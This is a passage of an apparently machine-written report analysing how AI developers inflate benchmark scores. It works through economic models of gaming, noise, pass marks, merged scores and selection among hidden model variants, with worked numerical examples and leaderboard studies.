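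In *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues used share prices, profits and later corrections to company accounts to estimate how unsure investors are about managers' motives. They concluded that the uncertainty is real but generally small. Their main estimates put it at 1.94% of a company's assets under one set of assumptions and 0.52% under a looser set. But it may not be small relative to the news in a profit announcement, because they also estimate that it deprives investors of information worth between half and one standard deviation of the true profit surprise.

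Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors know managers' motives fairly well because companies must publish so much about executives' pay and share dealings. Readers of benchmark scores have much less information about the motives of those reporting them, so the problem could be worse for them.

### How the weight and the gaming determine each other

The example with a weight of 0.5 assumed a fixed amount of inflation. In practice, developers have less reason to inflate a score when they see that readers give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2021) study this feedback in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

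Each developer has a quality, η (eta), and a gaming ability, γ (gamma), and readers see neither. Readers see the score *x* and estimate quality as β*x* plus a constant, which they choose so as to remove the average inflation. Raising the score by *b* points costs the developer *b*²/(2*m*γ), where *m* is the test's manipulability, the same for everyone. Each extra point of score raises the readers' estimate by β, and the developer goes on until the next point costs more than that, at *b* = *m*βγ. The published score is therefore

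$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

The developers who all inflated by 10 points are the special case in which β is 1 and *m*γ is 10 for everyone.

Suppose *m* is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. One unit might stand for 10 points on a benchmark. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the readers' estimate and the true quality. Readers who ignore the score and always guess average quality have an error of 1.

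Suppose nobody has rewarded high scores before, so scores have matched quality exactly and readers start with a weight of 1. Developers respond, the score becomes η + γ, and the readers' error is 1, the same as if they had ignored the score. When readers compare the new scores with the models' actual quality, they find that quality accounts for only half of the variation in scores, and they cut the weight to 0.5. Developers then game less, which makes the scores more informative, so readers raise the weight to 0.8. The next weights are about 0.61 and 0.73, and the swings keep shrinking.

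They settle where the weight is the right one for the gaming that it provokes. With a weight of β, inflation has a variance of β², so quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores. That share is also the best weight for readers to use, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta^3 + \beta = 1.$$

In equilibrium, readers give the score a weight of β ≈ 0.682, and their mean squared error is about 0.318. If one unit is 10 points, they are typically wrong by about 5.6 points, compared with 10 points if they ignored the score. Fischer and Verrecchia's equation is the same except for an extra term for honest measurement error, which lowers the weight further.

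### Committing to a lower weight

Readers can do better than 0.682 if they can fix the weight in advance and developers believe them. Once readers have removed the averages, the gap between their estimate and the true quality has two parts. They credit only a fraction β of any difference in quality, so they miss (1 − β)η, and they mistakenly credit β²γ of gaming. The mean squared error is therefore

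$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

It is smallest where 2β³ + β = 1, at β ≈ 0.590, and the error there is about 0.289.

| Weight | How readers arrive at it | Mean squared error | Developers' spending on gaming (100 at a weight of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They ignore the score | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.590 | They commit in advance | 0.289 | 35 |
| 0.682 | They adjust until nothing changes | 0.318 | 47 |
| 1 | They take differences in scores at face value | 1.000 | 100 |

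Frankel and Kartik explain why readers learn more by deliberately underusing the score. They separate the error that remains even when readers make the best use of the scores from the error readers add by using the wrong weight. At a weight of 0.682, readers add no error of their own, and a small step away from it adds very little. Lowering the weight to 0.672 adds only about 0.0004, but it also reduces gaming and makes the scores more informative, which cuts the first kind of error by about 0.0064. Lowering the weight further keeps reducing the total error until the weight reaches 0.590.

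Accuracy improves modestly. The error falls by 9%, which takes the typical mistake from about 5.6 points to 5.4. Halving or doubling *m* leaves the improvement at about 8%. Developers' spending on gaming falls more sharply, by a quarter.

Commitment can help readers far more if developers with weak models are also the most inclined to game their scores. Frankel and Kartik find this plausible for online sellers, because a seller who buys fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In the most extreme version of their model, readers who can commit make almost no error, while those who can't do hardly better than if they ignored the score. Among AI developers the correlation could easily be the opposite, since a large company can afford both better research and more private tests. A high score that is partly due to gaming would then still be a sign of a good model, and readers would lose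 less.

### Why readers find a lower weight hard to keep

Suppose readers announce a weight of 0.590, developers believe them, and the scores are then reported. Because developers gamed less in response, quality accounts for about 74% of the variation in scores, and the best weight for reading them is now 0.742. Switching to that weight would cut readers' error from 0.289 to 0.258. But developers who foresee the switch will game more from the start, so the weight returns to 0.682 and the error rises to 0.318.

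A single large reader that uses the same rule every year might resist the temptation to put more weight on scores, because breaking its commitment once would undermine it in later rounds. Frankel and Kartik have in mind companies like Google, which ranks websites whose owners try to game the ranking. Competing readers would find it much harder to resist. If 100 equal-sized firms buy AI models using a weight of 0.590 and one of them moves to 0.742, the average weight rises by only 0.0015. Developers then game barely more than before, and that firm makes better purchases than its rivals. The other 99 have the same reason to switch, and when they all do, the advantage disappears. Frankel and Kartik apply the argument to banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admission tests, and suggest that government intervention or collusion could hold the weight down.

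Most readers of AI benchmarks are in the same position as the 100 firms. A government department that buys models under a published formula could probably commit to that formula for its own purchases, but developers would still game their scores to influence other readers. A benchmark's publisher might try to lower the weight that all readers give the scores by rescaling them, though readers may be able to reverse the rescaling.

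*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a score can become less useful to its existing readers when more people start to rely on it. If a second, equally valuable group of readers starts using the benchmark in the example, developers gain twice as much from each point, which has the same effect as doubling *m*. The equilibrium weight falls from 0.682 to 0.5, and the error for the original readers rises from 0.318 to 0.5, even though the benchmark's questions have not changed.

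### Where the argument for a lower weight fails

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, under which each extra point of score moves the estimate by the same amount. If quality and gaming ability follow normal distributions, 0.682 remains an equilibrium even when readers may use any rule. But 0.590 is the best only among linear rules. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say that nonlinear rules typically do better, though linear ones are easier to commit to and to check. A buyer that accepts every model scoring above 75% is using a nonlinear rule, so it can't use this calculation to choose the cutoff.

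The model also assumes that gaming is pure waste. Training on a benchmark's style of question may teach an AI model something useful, and a reader who wants developers to do more of such training has a reason to raise the weight. Readers may also value gaming ability itself. A firm that plans to have an AI model adapted to its own narrow task might like a developer that is good at this kind of adaptation. In the worked example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the reader is trying to estimate, and quality the rest, the reader should instead commit to a weight above the equilibrium one. However, a reader who cares about the money developers waste on gaming should choose a weight below 0.590.

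Finally, gaming ability has to vary. If every developer has the same γ, their scores are all inflated by the same amount, so readers can subtract it, use a weight of 1, and have no error. A lower weight would still reduce waste, as in Stein's model, but it could not make the estimates more accurate. Frankel and Kartik give one exception, for tests with a maximum score. When several developers reach 100%, readers can't tell them apart even if all game equally well, and a lower weight can help because fewer developers then have a reason to push their scores to the maximum.

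## Does adding noise to scores deter gaming?

An evaluator can deliberately make a score noisier, for example by asking fewer questions or adding a random number to each result. Readers then give the score less weight because it is less informative, so they don't have to commit to giving it less weight than its accuracy justifies. Developers gain less from each extra point, so they game less. But noise also hides differences in quality, so readers can end up worse informed despite less gaming.

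### When readers want an estimate

In the running example, quality η and gaming ability γ each have a variance of 1, and the published score is η + βγ when readers give it a weight of β. Suppose the evaluator adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If one unit stands for 10 points, the noise typically moves a score by about 7 points. Quality now accounts for a share 1/(1.5 + β²) of the variation in scores, which is again the best weight for readers to use, so

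$$\beta = \frac{1}{1.5+\beta^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta^3 + 1.5\beta = 1.$$

Adding noise to Frankel and Kartik's model lowers the equilibrium weight from 0.682 to about 0.554. Inflation is proportional to the weight, so it falls by about 19%. Spending on gaming is proportional to the square of the weight, so it falls by 34%. But the readers' mean squared error rises from about 0.318 to 0.446, which takes their typical mistake from 5.6 points to 6.7. These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured them on real scores.

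The error has up to three parts. The last column below shows the outcome if readers could commit to a weight of 0.554 without noise.

| Source of error | No noise, weight 0.682 | Noise, weight 0.554 | No noise, committed weight 0.554 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in quality that readers miss | 0.101 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Gaming that readers credit as quality | 0.217 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Noise that readers credit as quality | 0 | 0.153 | 0 |
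| Total | 0.318 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

Noise reduces gaming exactly as much as the commitment would, but it adds an error of 0.153 that the commitment avoids. Less noise doesn't help either, because in this example the readers' equilibrium error always equals one minus the weight they put on the score. Anything that gives readers reason to put less weight on the score therefore makes them less accurate. An evaluator might still add noise if it cared more about the money developers waste than about accuracy.

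The calculation covers a single score. Ball (2025), summarised by Si and Zhou in a paper discussed below, extends the model to several measured features. In the extended model, readers do better seeing one combined score than every feature, because the lost detail discourages manipulation and eases the readers' commitment problem.

### When readers approve or reject

Many readers use a score to make a yes-or-no decision and don't need an estimate of quality. For example, a firm decides whether to buy access to a model, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that noise can help such readers.

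In their model, each developer has a type θ (theta) that the reader can't see. The developer chooses an effort *e*, which here means preparation that raises its score without improving its model. Effort costs *e*/θ, so better developers prepare more cheaply. The score is

$$s = e + \varepsilon/\rho,$$

where ε (epsilon) is a random error that averages zero and ρ (rho) is the precision of the test. Approval is worth 1 to every developer. The reader gains by approving types above some threshold and loses by approving the others, and without a test it would reject everyone.

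A developer facing a pass mark can reasonably do nothing and hope for a lucky score, or prepare enough to clear the mark with some margin for bad luck. Preparing only halfway costs money and still usually ends in rejection.

Greater precision helps the reader directly because developers that do nothing pass by luck less often, and good developers that prepare fail by bad luck less often. But preparation also leads to approval more reliably, so more weak developers prepare, which Si and Zhou call the strategic effect. When the test is already precise, luck plays little part, so more precision adds very little direct benefit. The strategic effect then outweighs the direct benefits, because each weak developer that newly decides to prepare goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval.

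Si and Zhou illustrate this with types spread evenly from 5 to 15 and a reader who gains θ − 11 from each approval. Two in five developers are then worth approving, and a reader who could see every type would gain 0.80 per applicant. Solving their equations for noise with a double-exponential distribution, one of the two kinds they plot, gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weakest type that prepares | Good developers approved | Bad developers approved | Reader's gain per applicant |
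|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 76% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 3.8 | 10.0 | 79% | 19% | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 86% | 36% | 0.40 |
| Almost 0 | 7.8 | 100% | 54% | 0.28 |

A little more precision helps the reader at first. But if the evaluator removes nearly all the noise, the reader loses almost 40% of its gain, because more than half of the bad developers now prepare and pass. Developers' overall approval rate, however, rises from 43% in the second row to 72% in the last, and Si and Zhou prove that under fairly general conditions, more precision benefits the average developer once precision is high. Developers who call for more precise tests may therefore be asking for something that harms readers.

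The result depends on weak developers jumping from little effort to a lot, but not on the exact cost of effort. In Si and Zhou's simulations, it also appears when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and when developers can only choose between preparing fully and not at all.

The linear case that Si and Zhou use for comparison has no such jump. There the developer's reward is the reader's estimate of its type, so every extra point is worth the same, and every developer raises its score by the same amount. More precision makes them all raise their scores further, but the reader can subtract the common amount, and the estimates become more informative. More precision also helps in the running example, even though developers there differ in their ability to game scores.

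### Why a firm pass mark removes the need for noise

The pitfall also disappears if the reader can commit to a pass mark. With almost no noise, a developer prepares only if reaching the mark costs less than approval is worth to it. In the example, this is true when the developer's type is above the mark, so a pass mark of 11 would attract exactly the developers the reader wants, and the reader would gain 0.80 per applicant.

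The reader has trouble keeping to a mark of 11 once the scores are in. A score just below the mark almost certainly comes from a good developer that had bad luck, so the reader would like to approve it. Developers foresee this leniency, and weaker ones start to prepare for the lower mark. Because preparation is harder for them, they aim for a smaller margin above the mark, so they make up a disproportionate share of the scores near it. The mark keeps falling until the reader is indifferent between approving and rejecting a developer that scores exactly at it. In the example, the mark falls to 7.8 and the reader's gain falls to 0.28.

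A reader who can commit to a mark sets it high enough that no bad developer prepares. More precise scores then encourage only good developers to prepare, and Si and Zhou prove that the added precision always helps the reader. They also find that committing to the mark helps the reader at least as much as committing to a level of noise.

Noise can deter gaming only if the evaluator publicly fixes the amount before developers prepare. An evaluator that can choose the precision privately will always choose the most precise test available, because developers can't adjust their effort to a choice they don't see. Developers expect this and prepare for that test, so they aren't deterred.

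Competition between developers can substitute for commitment. A reader with one contract to award and two applicants will choose the higher score whether it decides the rule before or after the test, so it has no pass mark to relax. Si and Zhou show that the better developer wins as noise vanishes, and there is no pitfall. A fixed quota of approvals may help in a similar way. Noise is therefore more useful to a regulator that can approve any number of models than to a firm that will buy exactly one.

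### Giving weak developers a chance of approval

The reader of a score can also randomize its decision instead of adding noise to the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which half of the applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a loss equal to half the value of acceptance. If the reader accepts only applicants with the higher result, they will all have it, and the reader learns nothing. Any rule without randomness is right only 50% of the time.

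Now suppose the reader accepts every applicant with the higher result and tosses a coin for each of the others. Imitation would raise an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, but that gain only equals the effort it takes, so the applicant doesn't bother. The reader is right about all of the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall. However, it knowingly accepts a quarter of all applicants in error.

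Braverman and Garg also ask which rule is best when the reader values the accuracy of its decisions minus the effort that qualified applicants waste. They prove that, if the effort that manipulation takes meets certain regularity conditions, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate. The proof assumes that the reader counts the wasted effort at full value. A reader who cares only about accuracy may do better with a rule that lets some applicants manipulate.

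These results depend on the reader keeping a promise to decide at random. When nobody manipulates, the reader can tell from the results exactly who is unqualified, and would rather reject all of those applicants than toss coins. Braverman and Garg prove that the same temptation undermines every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. They also note that the law may require a decision-maker to treat identical applicants identically, and that one reader among many has little reason to keep tossing coins. Each of the 100 competing firms similarly had little reason to keep to a low weight.

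In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) find the best test for a reader who cares only about accurate approvals. The test uses a stricter standard than the reader's real one, and it gives developers below the stricter standard a chance of approval just large enough that they gain nothing by falsifying a result to reach it.

A numerical case, using values from their illustrations, shows why both parts are needed. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2, where 0 is the lowest quality the reader wants to approve, and the reader gains or loses an amount equal to the quality of what it approves. With perfect information it would gain 0.40 per applicant. Making a model of quality *s* look like one of quality *t* costs the developer

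$$\gamma\,\frac{t-s}{1+(t-s)},$$

measured as a share of the value of approval. Here γ is not a developer's private gaming ability, as in the running example, but a cost level that applies to everyone and that the evaluator knows. Let it be 1.3.

If the test passes every model that scores 0 or more, even the worst developer gains by falsifying, since raising its score from −3 to 0 lowers its payoff by 0.975 and approval raises it by 1. Every developer then passes, and the reader does best to ignore the test and reject them all, because their average quality is −0.5.

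Raising the pass mark to 2, the highest possible quality, helps considerably. Developers with quality below about −1.33 no longer find falsification worthwhile. All the others reach the mark, including 44% of the developers the reader wants to reject, and the reader gains 0.22 per applicant.

The best test keeps the mark at 2 but gives some lower scores a chance of approval. Falsifying a score of −0.5 to reach the mark would use up 0.929 of the value of approval, leaving the developer a gain of 0.071. If the test approves a score of −0.5 with a probability of 7.1%, the developer gains nothing by falsifying. The same rule gives a score of −1 a 2.5% chance and a score just below 0 a 13.3% chance. Scores below −1.33 have no chance of approval.

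With this test, the reader approves every acceptable developer and only 2.6% of the unacceptable ones, gaining 0.393 per applicant. The wrong approvals reduce its gain by less than 2% compared with perfect information. A small, well-targeted chance of approval helps the reader much more here than a coin toss does in Braverman and Garg's example.

How well the best test works depends on the cost of falsification:

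| Cost level γ | Operating standard | Acceptable developers approved | Unacceptable developers approved | Reader's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.400 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 2.6% | 0.393 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% | 0.306 |

At the highest falsification cost considered, the test needs no randomness, because a pass mark of 1 is strict enough to discourage every unacceptable developer from falsifying. At the lowest cost considered, the evaluator also has to reject a fifth of the acceptable developers, because very weak developers would find falsification worthwhile if it always approved top scores. When falsification costs nothing, no test of this kind gives the reader any information.

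The test also leaves a lot of gaming in place. Acceptable developers with a quality below 2 are supposed to falsify their results up to the mark. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it helps the reader tell these developers from the others. Their best test therefore encourages manipulation, while Braverman and Garg's best rule prevents it. When γ is 1.3, the average acceptable developer spends 59% of the value of approval on falsification. Only Braverman and Garg count such spending as a loss when they evaluate a rule.

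Commitment is easier here because the evaluator can commit on the reader's behalf. The evaluator runs the lottery inside the test and publishes only "approve" or "reject". A reader who sees "approve" can't tell a weak model that won the lottery from a good one, but follows the recommendation because most approved models are good. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the reader would gain nothing by also committing to how they will use the results. If the evaluator published the underlying scores too, the reader would reject the weak models that had won the lottery, which would remove the deterrent.

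The evaluator also has to know how hard it is for a developer to falsify its score. If this is easier than the evaluator assumed, the developer's small chance of approval will be too low to keep it from falsifying its score to reach the mark. The test therefore doesn't solve the problem in the running example, which comes from hidden differences in developers' ability to game scores.

### Noise in claims that nobody can check

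Noise can make even cheap talk more informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to an example in Myerson (1991), in which a message is carried by a pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. The receiver knows which situation it is if the pigeon arrives, but can't be sure if it doesn't, because it may have got lost.

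A reliable pigeon would be useless. If it didn't arrive, the receiver would know that the other situation held and would respond in a way the sender dislikes so much that the sender would release the pigeon in both situations. With the payoffs in a 2007 blog post, *example where imperfect message*, the unreliable pigeon raises the receiver's average payoff from 2 to 2.25 and the sender's from 1 to 1.5.

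Blume and colleagues add noise to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a speaker who wants to exaggerate moderately can credibly report only a range. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a developer wants readers to think its AI model is 10 points better than it is. Without noise, at most two statements are believable, "below 30" and "above 30". If one message in 126 is replaced by a random one, and the reader can't tell when this has happened, three statements become believable, for qualities of 0 to 4, 4 to 32 and 32 to 100.

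Developers in the lowest band use nearly all the available wordings, so a garbled message almost always looks like one of theirs. A reader who sees a lowest-band message allows for the chance of an error and estimates 10, although the true average in that band is 2. A developer whose quality is 4 would like an estimate of 14. With noise, a lowest-band message leads to an estimate of 10 and a middle-band message to 18. Both are 4 points away from 14, so the developer has no reason to exaggerate. Without noise, the lowest-band message would lead to an estimate of only 2.

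The noise reduces the reader's mean squared error only slightly, from 308 to 300 square points. The finer statements cut the error by 28, but the garbled messages and the reader's allowance for them add back about 20. No neutral go-between could do better by passing on or scrambling messages. If the developer wants to seem 5 points better than it is, as in the example in the report's first section, the best level of noise reduces the error by only 0.6%.

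Noise helps more when the conflict is sharper, up to a point. If the developer wants to seem between 25 and 50 points better, it can't say anything credible without noise, but any amount of noise makes some communication possible. If it wants to seem 30 points better, garbling about 13% of messages cuts the reader's error by 16%. Beyond 50 points, noise can't help.

Noise also fails at certain exact levels of exaggeration, such as 12.5 points, where ordinary statements are already as informative as possible. More importantly, noise can help only if the developer has a preferred estimate that is not too far from the truth. Si and Zhou point out that this mechanism is absent from their model because the developer always wants approval. It is absent from most benchmark scores for the same reason.

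### Experiments with noisy signals

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) and Jeitschko and Normann (2012) study how noise affects costly signalling and test their predictions in laboratory experiments. According to Si and Zhou, both studies use only two types of sender and focus on how behaviour differs with and without noise.

This design is well suited to testing whether people signal differently when luck affects the result, but less suited to testing the pitfall of precision. In Si and Zhou's model, the pitfall arises because a range of middling developers join in one after another as the test improves. A direct test would give participants many types, raise the precision in steps and measure the reader's payoff at each step. Si and Zhou support their claim about the pitfall with proofs and simulations but report no experiment.

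### How much noise is enough

A random decision rule is hard to stick to, so Braverman and Garg consider adding noise to the applicants' features instead, which they suggest a policymaker could do by restricting what the decision-maker sees. They construct cases in which a fixed rule applied to noisy features is more accurate than any fixed rule applied to exact ones. In some of these cases, the noise also corrects unfairness between two equally qualified groups that differ only in how easily they can manipulate their features.

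An adapted version of their two-group example shows how this works. Suppose half of all developers are strong and half are weak, approval is worth $10 million, and a weak developer can imitate a strong one for $4 million. With an exact test, every weak developer does so, and the reader is right half the time. Now suppose the test gives the wrong result 30% of the time. An honest weak developer passes 30% of the time, and one that games passes 70% of the time. Gaming therefore raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, which is worth $4 million on average. Since that only equals the cost of gaming, weak developers have no reason to do it. The reader approves every model that passes and is right 70% of the time.

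Here the reader doesn't have to commit to anything in advance. Seven in ten of the models that pass are strong, so the reader does best by approving them, and it can't recover the exact result. The evaluator only has to make sure the noise is actually added.

The same calculation gives the least noise that deters gaming at other costs:

| Cost of gaming | Share of results that must be wrong | Reader's accuracy |
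|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 10% | 90% |
| $4 million | 30% | 70% |
| $1 million | 45% | 55% |
| $10 million or more | None | 100% |

Noise therefore works best when gaming costs almost enough to deter weak developers by itself. If gaming is cheap, deterring it takes so much noise that the test loses nearly all its information. If gaming already costs as much as approval is worth, noise only adds mistakes.

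The amount of noise also has to be about right. If the test in the $4 million case is wrong only 20% of the time, gaming raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, every weak developer does it, and the reader's accuracy falls back to 50%. The same happens if the evaluator sets the noise at 30% and gaming actually costs $3 million. An evaluator that is unsure of the cost has to add extra noise, and each additional percentage point of wrong results lowers the reader's accuracy by a point.

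All these gains arise when the reader approves or rejects and can't hold to a strict enough pass mark. If the reader can hold to one, Si and Zhou's results support using the most precise test available. In the running example, every level of noise left a reader who wants to estimate quality from a single score worse off.

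## Can developers and readers undo noise or a deliberate correction?

An evaluator that expects inflated scores can alter them before publication, but readers who know how it altered them can often work out the originals. Noise is harder for readers to reverse. But a developer that can take the test repeatedly can average the noise away or wait for a score that is high by chance.

### Deductions and compressed scales

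Suppose an evaluator thinks developers inflate their scores by 10 points on average and announces that it will deduct 10 points from every result. A model that earned 80% on the test is now published at 70%. Readers who used to subtract 10 points themselves stop, and reach the same estimate as before. An extra point on the test still adds a point to the published score, so developers have as much reason to inflate their scores as before. The deduction helps only readers who didn't know about the inflation.

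A compressed scale fails for a similar reason. In the running example, the equilibrium weight is 0.682, and readers would do better to commit to 0.590. The evaluator might try to lower the weight by halving all differences, so that a model 10 points above average appears only 5 points above it. Readers who know this undo it by putting a weight of 1.36 on each published point. Two extra points on the test then add one published point and raise the estimate by 1.36, as they would have without the halving. If the evaluator instead publishes its own estimates, calculated with a weight of 0.590, readers stretch the differences between them by 16%, which restores the weight of 0.682.

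Frankel and Kartik can recommend a lower weight because their decision-maker sets its own rule and keeps to it. A benchmark's publisher controls what readers see but not how they use it. If readers can work out the original score from the published one, they will behave as if they had seen the original. The publisher can therefore change their behaviour only by withholding information. For example, it could report broad bands instead of exact scores, add noise, or merge several results into one number.

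### Merging several tests into one score

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019, final version 2025) derives the best way to combine results from several tests when a developer can game each of them. In the model, the developer may be better at gaming some tests than others. The evaluator announces a weight for each test and publishes only the weighted total. Readers can interpret the total as they like, so the weights must meet a condition Ball calls obedience, which requires that a total one point higher justify an estimate exactly one point higher.

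Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds a second test that developers can't game, perhaps a few tasks graded by outside experts. This test has an honest measurement error with a variance of 1, the same as the variance of quality. Solving Ball's equations gives these results:

| What readers see | Weight on the gameable test | Weight on the second test | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
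| Both results | 0.590 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Only the combined score | 0.522 | 0.285 | 0.193 |
| Both results, with weights they commit to | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.188 |

(The 0.590 in the first row matches the earlier committed weight by coincidence.)

The combined score gives the gameable test less weight than readers would choose, and the second test more. If readers could see both results after developers had responded to these weights, they would switch to 0.647 and 0.176. But they can't tell from the total how much came from each test. Developers know this, so they inflate the gameable result 11% less than when readers see both results, and spend 22% less doing so. Readers' error falls by 6%, which is about 70% of what they would gain by committing to the best weights.

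The gain can also be negligible. In Ball's two-test example, the tests are equally accurate without gaming, and the standard deviation of gaming ability is twice as large on one test as on the other. Merging the results reduces the error by less than 0.2%. Merging doesn't reduce the error at all if gaming makes every test less informative in the same proportion, or if all developers game equally well.

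Merging also stops working if readers can find the separate results. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen (2026) were able to analyse its results question by question in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, so readers could have replaced the average with any weighting they preferred. A developer with one very good result also has a reason to publish it separately.

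Ball proves that adding noise to the combined score never improves it, which extends the earlier finding for a single score. Ball assumes that developers care only about the estimate they expect on average. Developers that dislike risk might game less if they didn't know which test would count.

### Noise that changes with every submission

Noise can deter gaming when readers approve or reject, as in Si and Zhou's model, but only if each developer gets a single draw of the noise. Suppose the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points and draws it afresh for every submission. If a developer submits the same model 27 times, the number of private variants that Singh and colleagues traced to Meta, it can average the results and cut the standard deviation to 2/√27, or about 0.4 points. It then knows almost exactly which changes to its model raise the score, while a reader who sees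 one result still faces noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

If the developer can also choose which result to publish, it can exploit the noise to pass. In the earlier example, where the test gave the wrong result 30% of the time, readers were right about 70% of developers, and weak developers had no reason to game the test. But a weak developer that takes the test five times, without any gaming, has an 83% chance of passing at least once. If every developer does this and readers approve every developer that has passed at least once, readers are right about only 58% of developers.

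For percentage scores, the gain depends on the number of attempts and on how much luck varies between them. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score, which measures how far luck in the choice of questions typically moves it, is

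$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. Choosing the best variant therefore adds about 3.6 points, and the developer can expect to publish 83.6% although none of its variants is better than 80%. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two sources of luck together have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and choosing the best variant adds about 5.4.

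These figures assume that the 27 draws are independent, as if each variant had its own 500 questions. In practice, all the variants answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every variant scores higher, so the developer gains only from luck that differs between variants. If the variants' luck has a correlation of ρ (rho, which stood for precision earlier), the gain from selection without added noise is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent draws.

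Yang and Chen measured this correlation for five fine-tuned versions of a small language model, scored by their average on MMLU and GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The correlation was 0.46 if luck meant which questions the test included, and 0.92 if it also meant which subjects MMLU covered. The first figure mostly reflects luck on GSM8K, which had a correlation of only 0.40 even though the models were so similar. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, compared with 14,042 in MMLU, so it accounts for 91% of the luck in the average.

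The table applies these correlations to the 500-question example for illustration:

| Correlation between variants' luck | Gain from choosing the best of 27 | Gain if the evaluator adds fresh noise each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.46 | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.92 | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |
| 1 (the same model, giving the same answers) | 0 | 4.0 points |

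If the variants are very similar, nearly all of the inflation comes from the noise that the evaluator added.

### How much selection matters in practice

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of selection directly. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of training settings and measured how much higher the test score was for the combination that did best on the test questions than for the one that did best on separate validation data. In 20 of the 24 pairings of model design and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, it was about half that variation.

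Picking the best of thirty equally good variants with independent luck would raise the score by about two standard errors. The comparison with Fregonara and colleagues' results is rough, because their variation between runs also includes changes in the training data. Their candidates also differed in real quality, so luck had less influence on which one won. In more than 40% of the runs on the image benchmarks, the same combination of settings came first on both sets of data.

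Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings hardly changed when every model's settings were chosen on the test data. This fits the earlier result that inflation common to all developers does little harm. Undisclosed testing is a bigger concern for readers when one developer has tested 27 variants and another has tested only one.

For readers who don't know how many variants a developer tested, Yang and Chen propose calculating how many hidden variants it would take to make a model's lead over a rival statistically insignificant. That number depends on how similar the variants are. Under the correlations they consider, 27 variants raise the lead needed for significance as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would.

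In an analysis of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if no developer had selected among variants. One of the other three, the third-placed model's lead, would no longer be significant if its developer had tested as few as three variants. A lead on a later version of the leaderboard remained significant under every adjustment shown. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few gaps that would otherwise be significant.

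### Fixing the noise and limiting the attempts

An evaluator can prevent averaging by drawing the noise once for each model and reusing it whenever the developer resubmits that model. A developer could get around this by making a trivial change and submitting the result as a new model. Drawing the noise once per developer is safer because it moves the scores of all 27 variants by the same amount. In the independent case, the gain from selection then falls from 5.4 points back to 3.6. But the developer can still compare its own variants exactly, and readers may be able to estimate its noise over several releases by comparing its scores with its results elsewhere.

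A limit on submissions has to be tight to make much difference. If each attempt gets fresh noise and the draws are independent, the best of three attempts gains about 2.3 points, the best of ten 4.1, and the best of 100 only 6.7. Cutting the limit from 100 to 27 reduces the gain by just 1.3 points. A limit also fails if a developer can open several accounts, or has the questions and can run the test privately.

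If the evaluator publishes every attempt, readers can average the 27 results or adjust the top score for being the highest of 27. This works only if developers can't try the test elsewhere first. A rule that developers must report all attempts would have to cover those private trials too.

A fresh final test deals with selection more directly. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, hides the answers to its test questions and splits the questions into two parts. It uses one part for the scores participants see during the competition and the other for the final ranking. In the example with 27 equal variants, the one that came first with 83.6% has an expected score of 80% on 500 new questions, because its luck on the first set does not carry over. But if the developer sees the final score and submits again, the second set of questions needs replacing too.

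None of this protects a benchmark whose questions and answers are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* reports that a small model built to cheat scored 92% on MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard the paper used for comparison, scored 80.9%.

 The same 2025 paper gives the cheating model 91.8% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the leaderboard's best model, GPT-4o, 86.3%.

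### The Ladder

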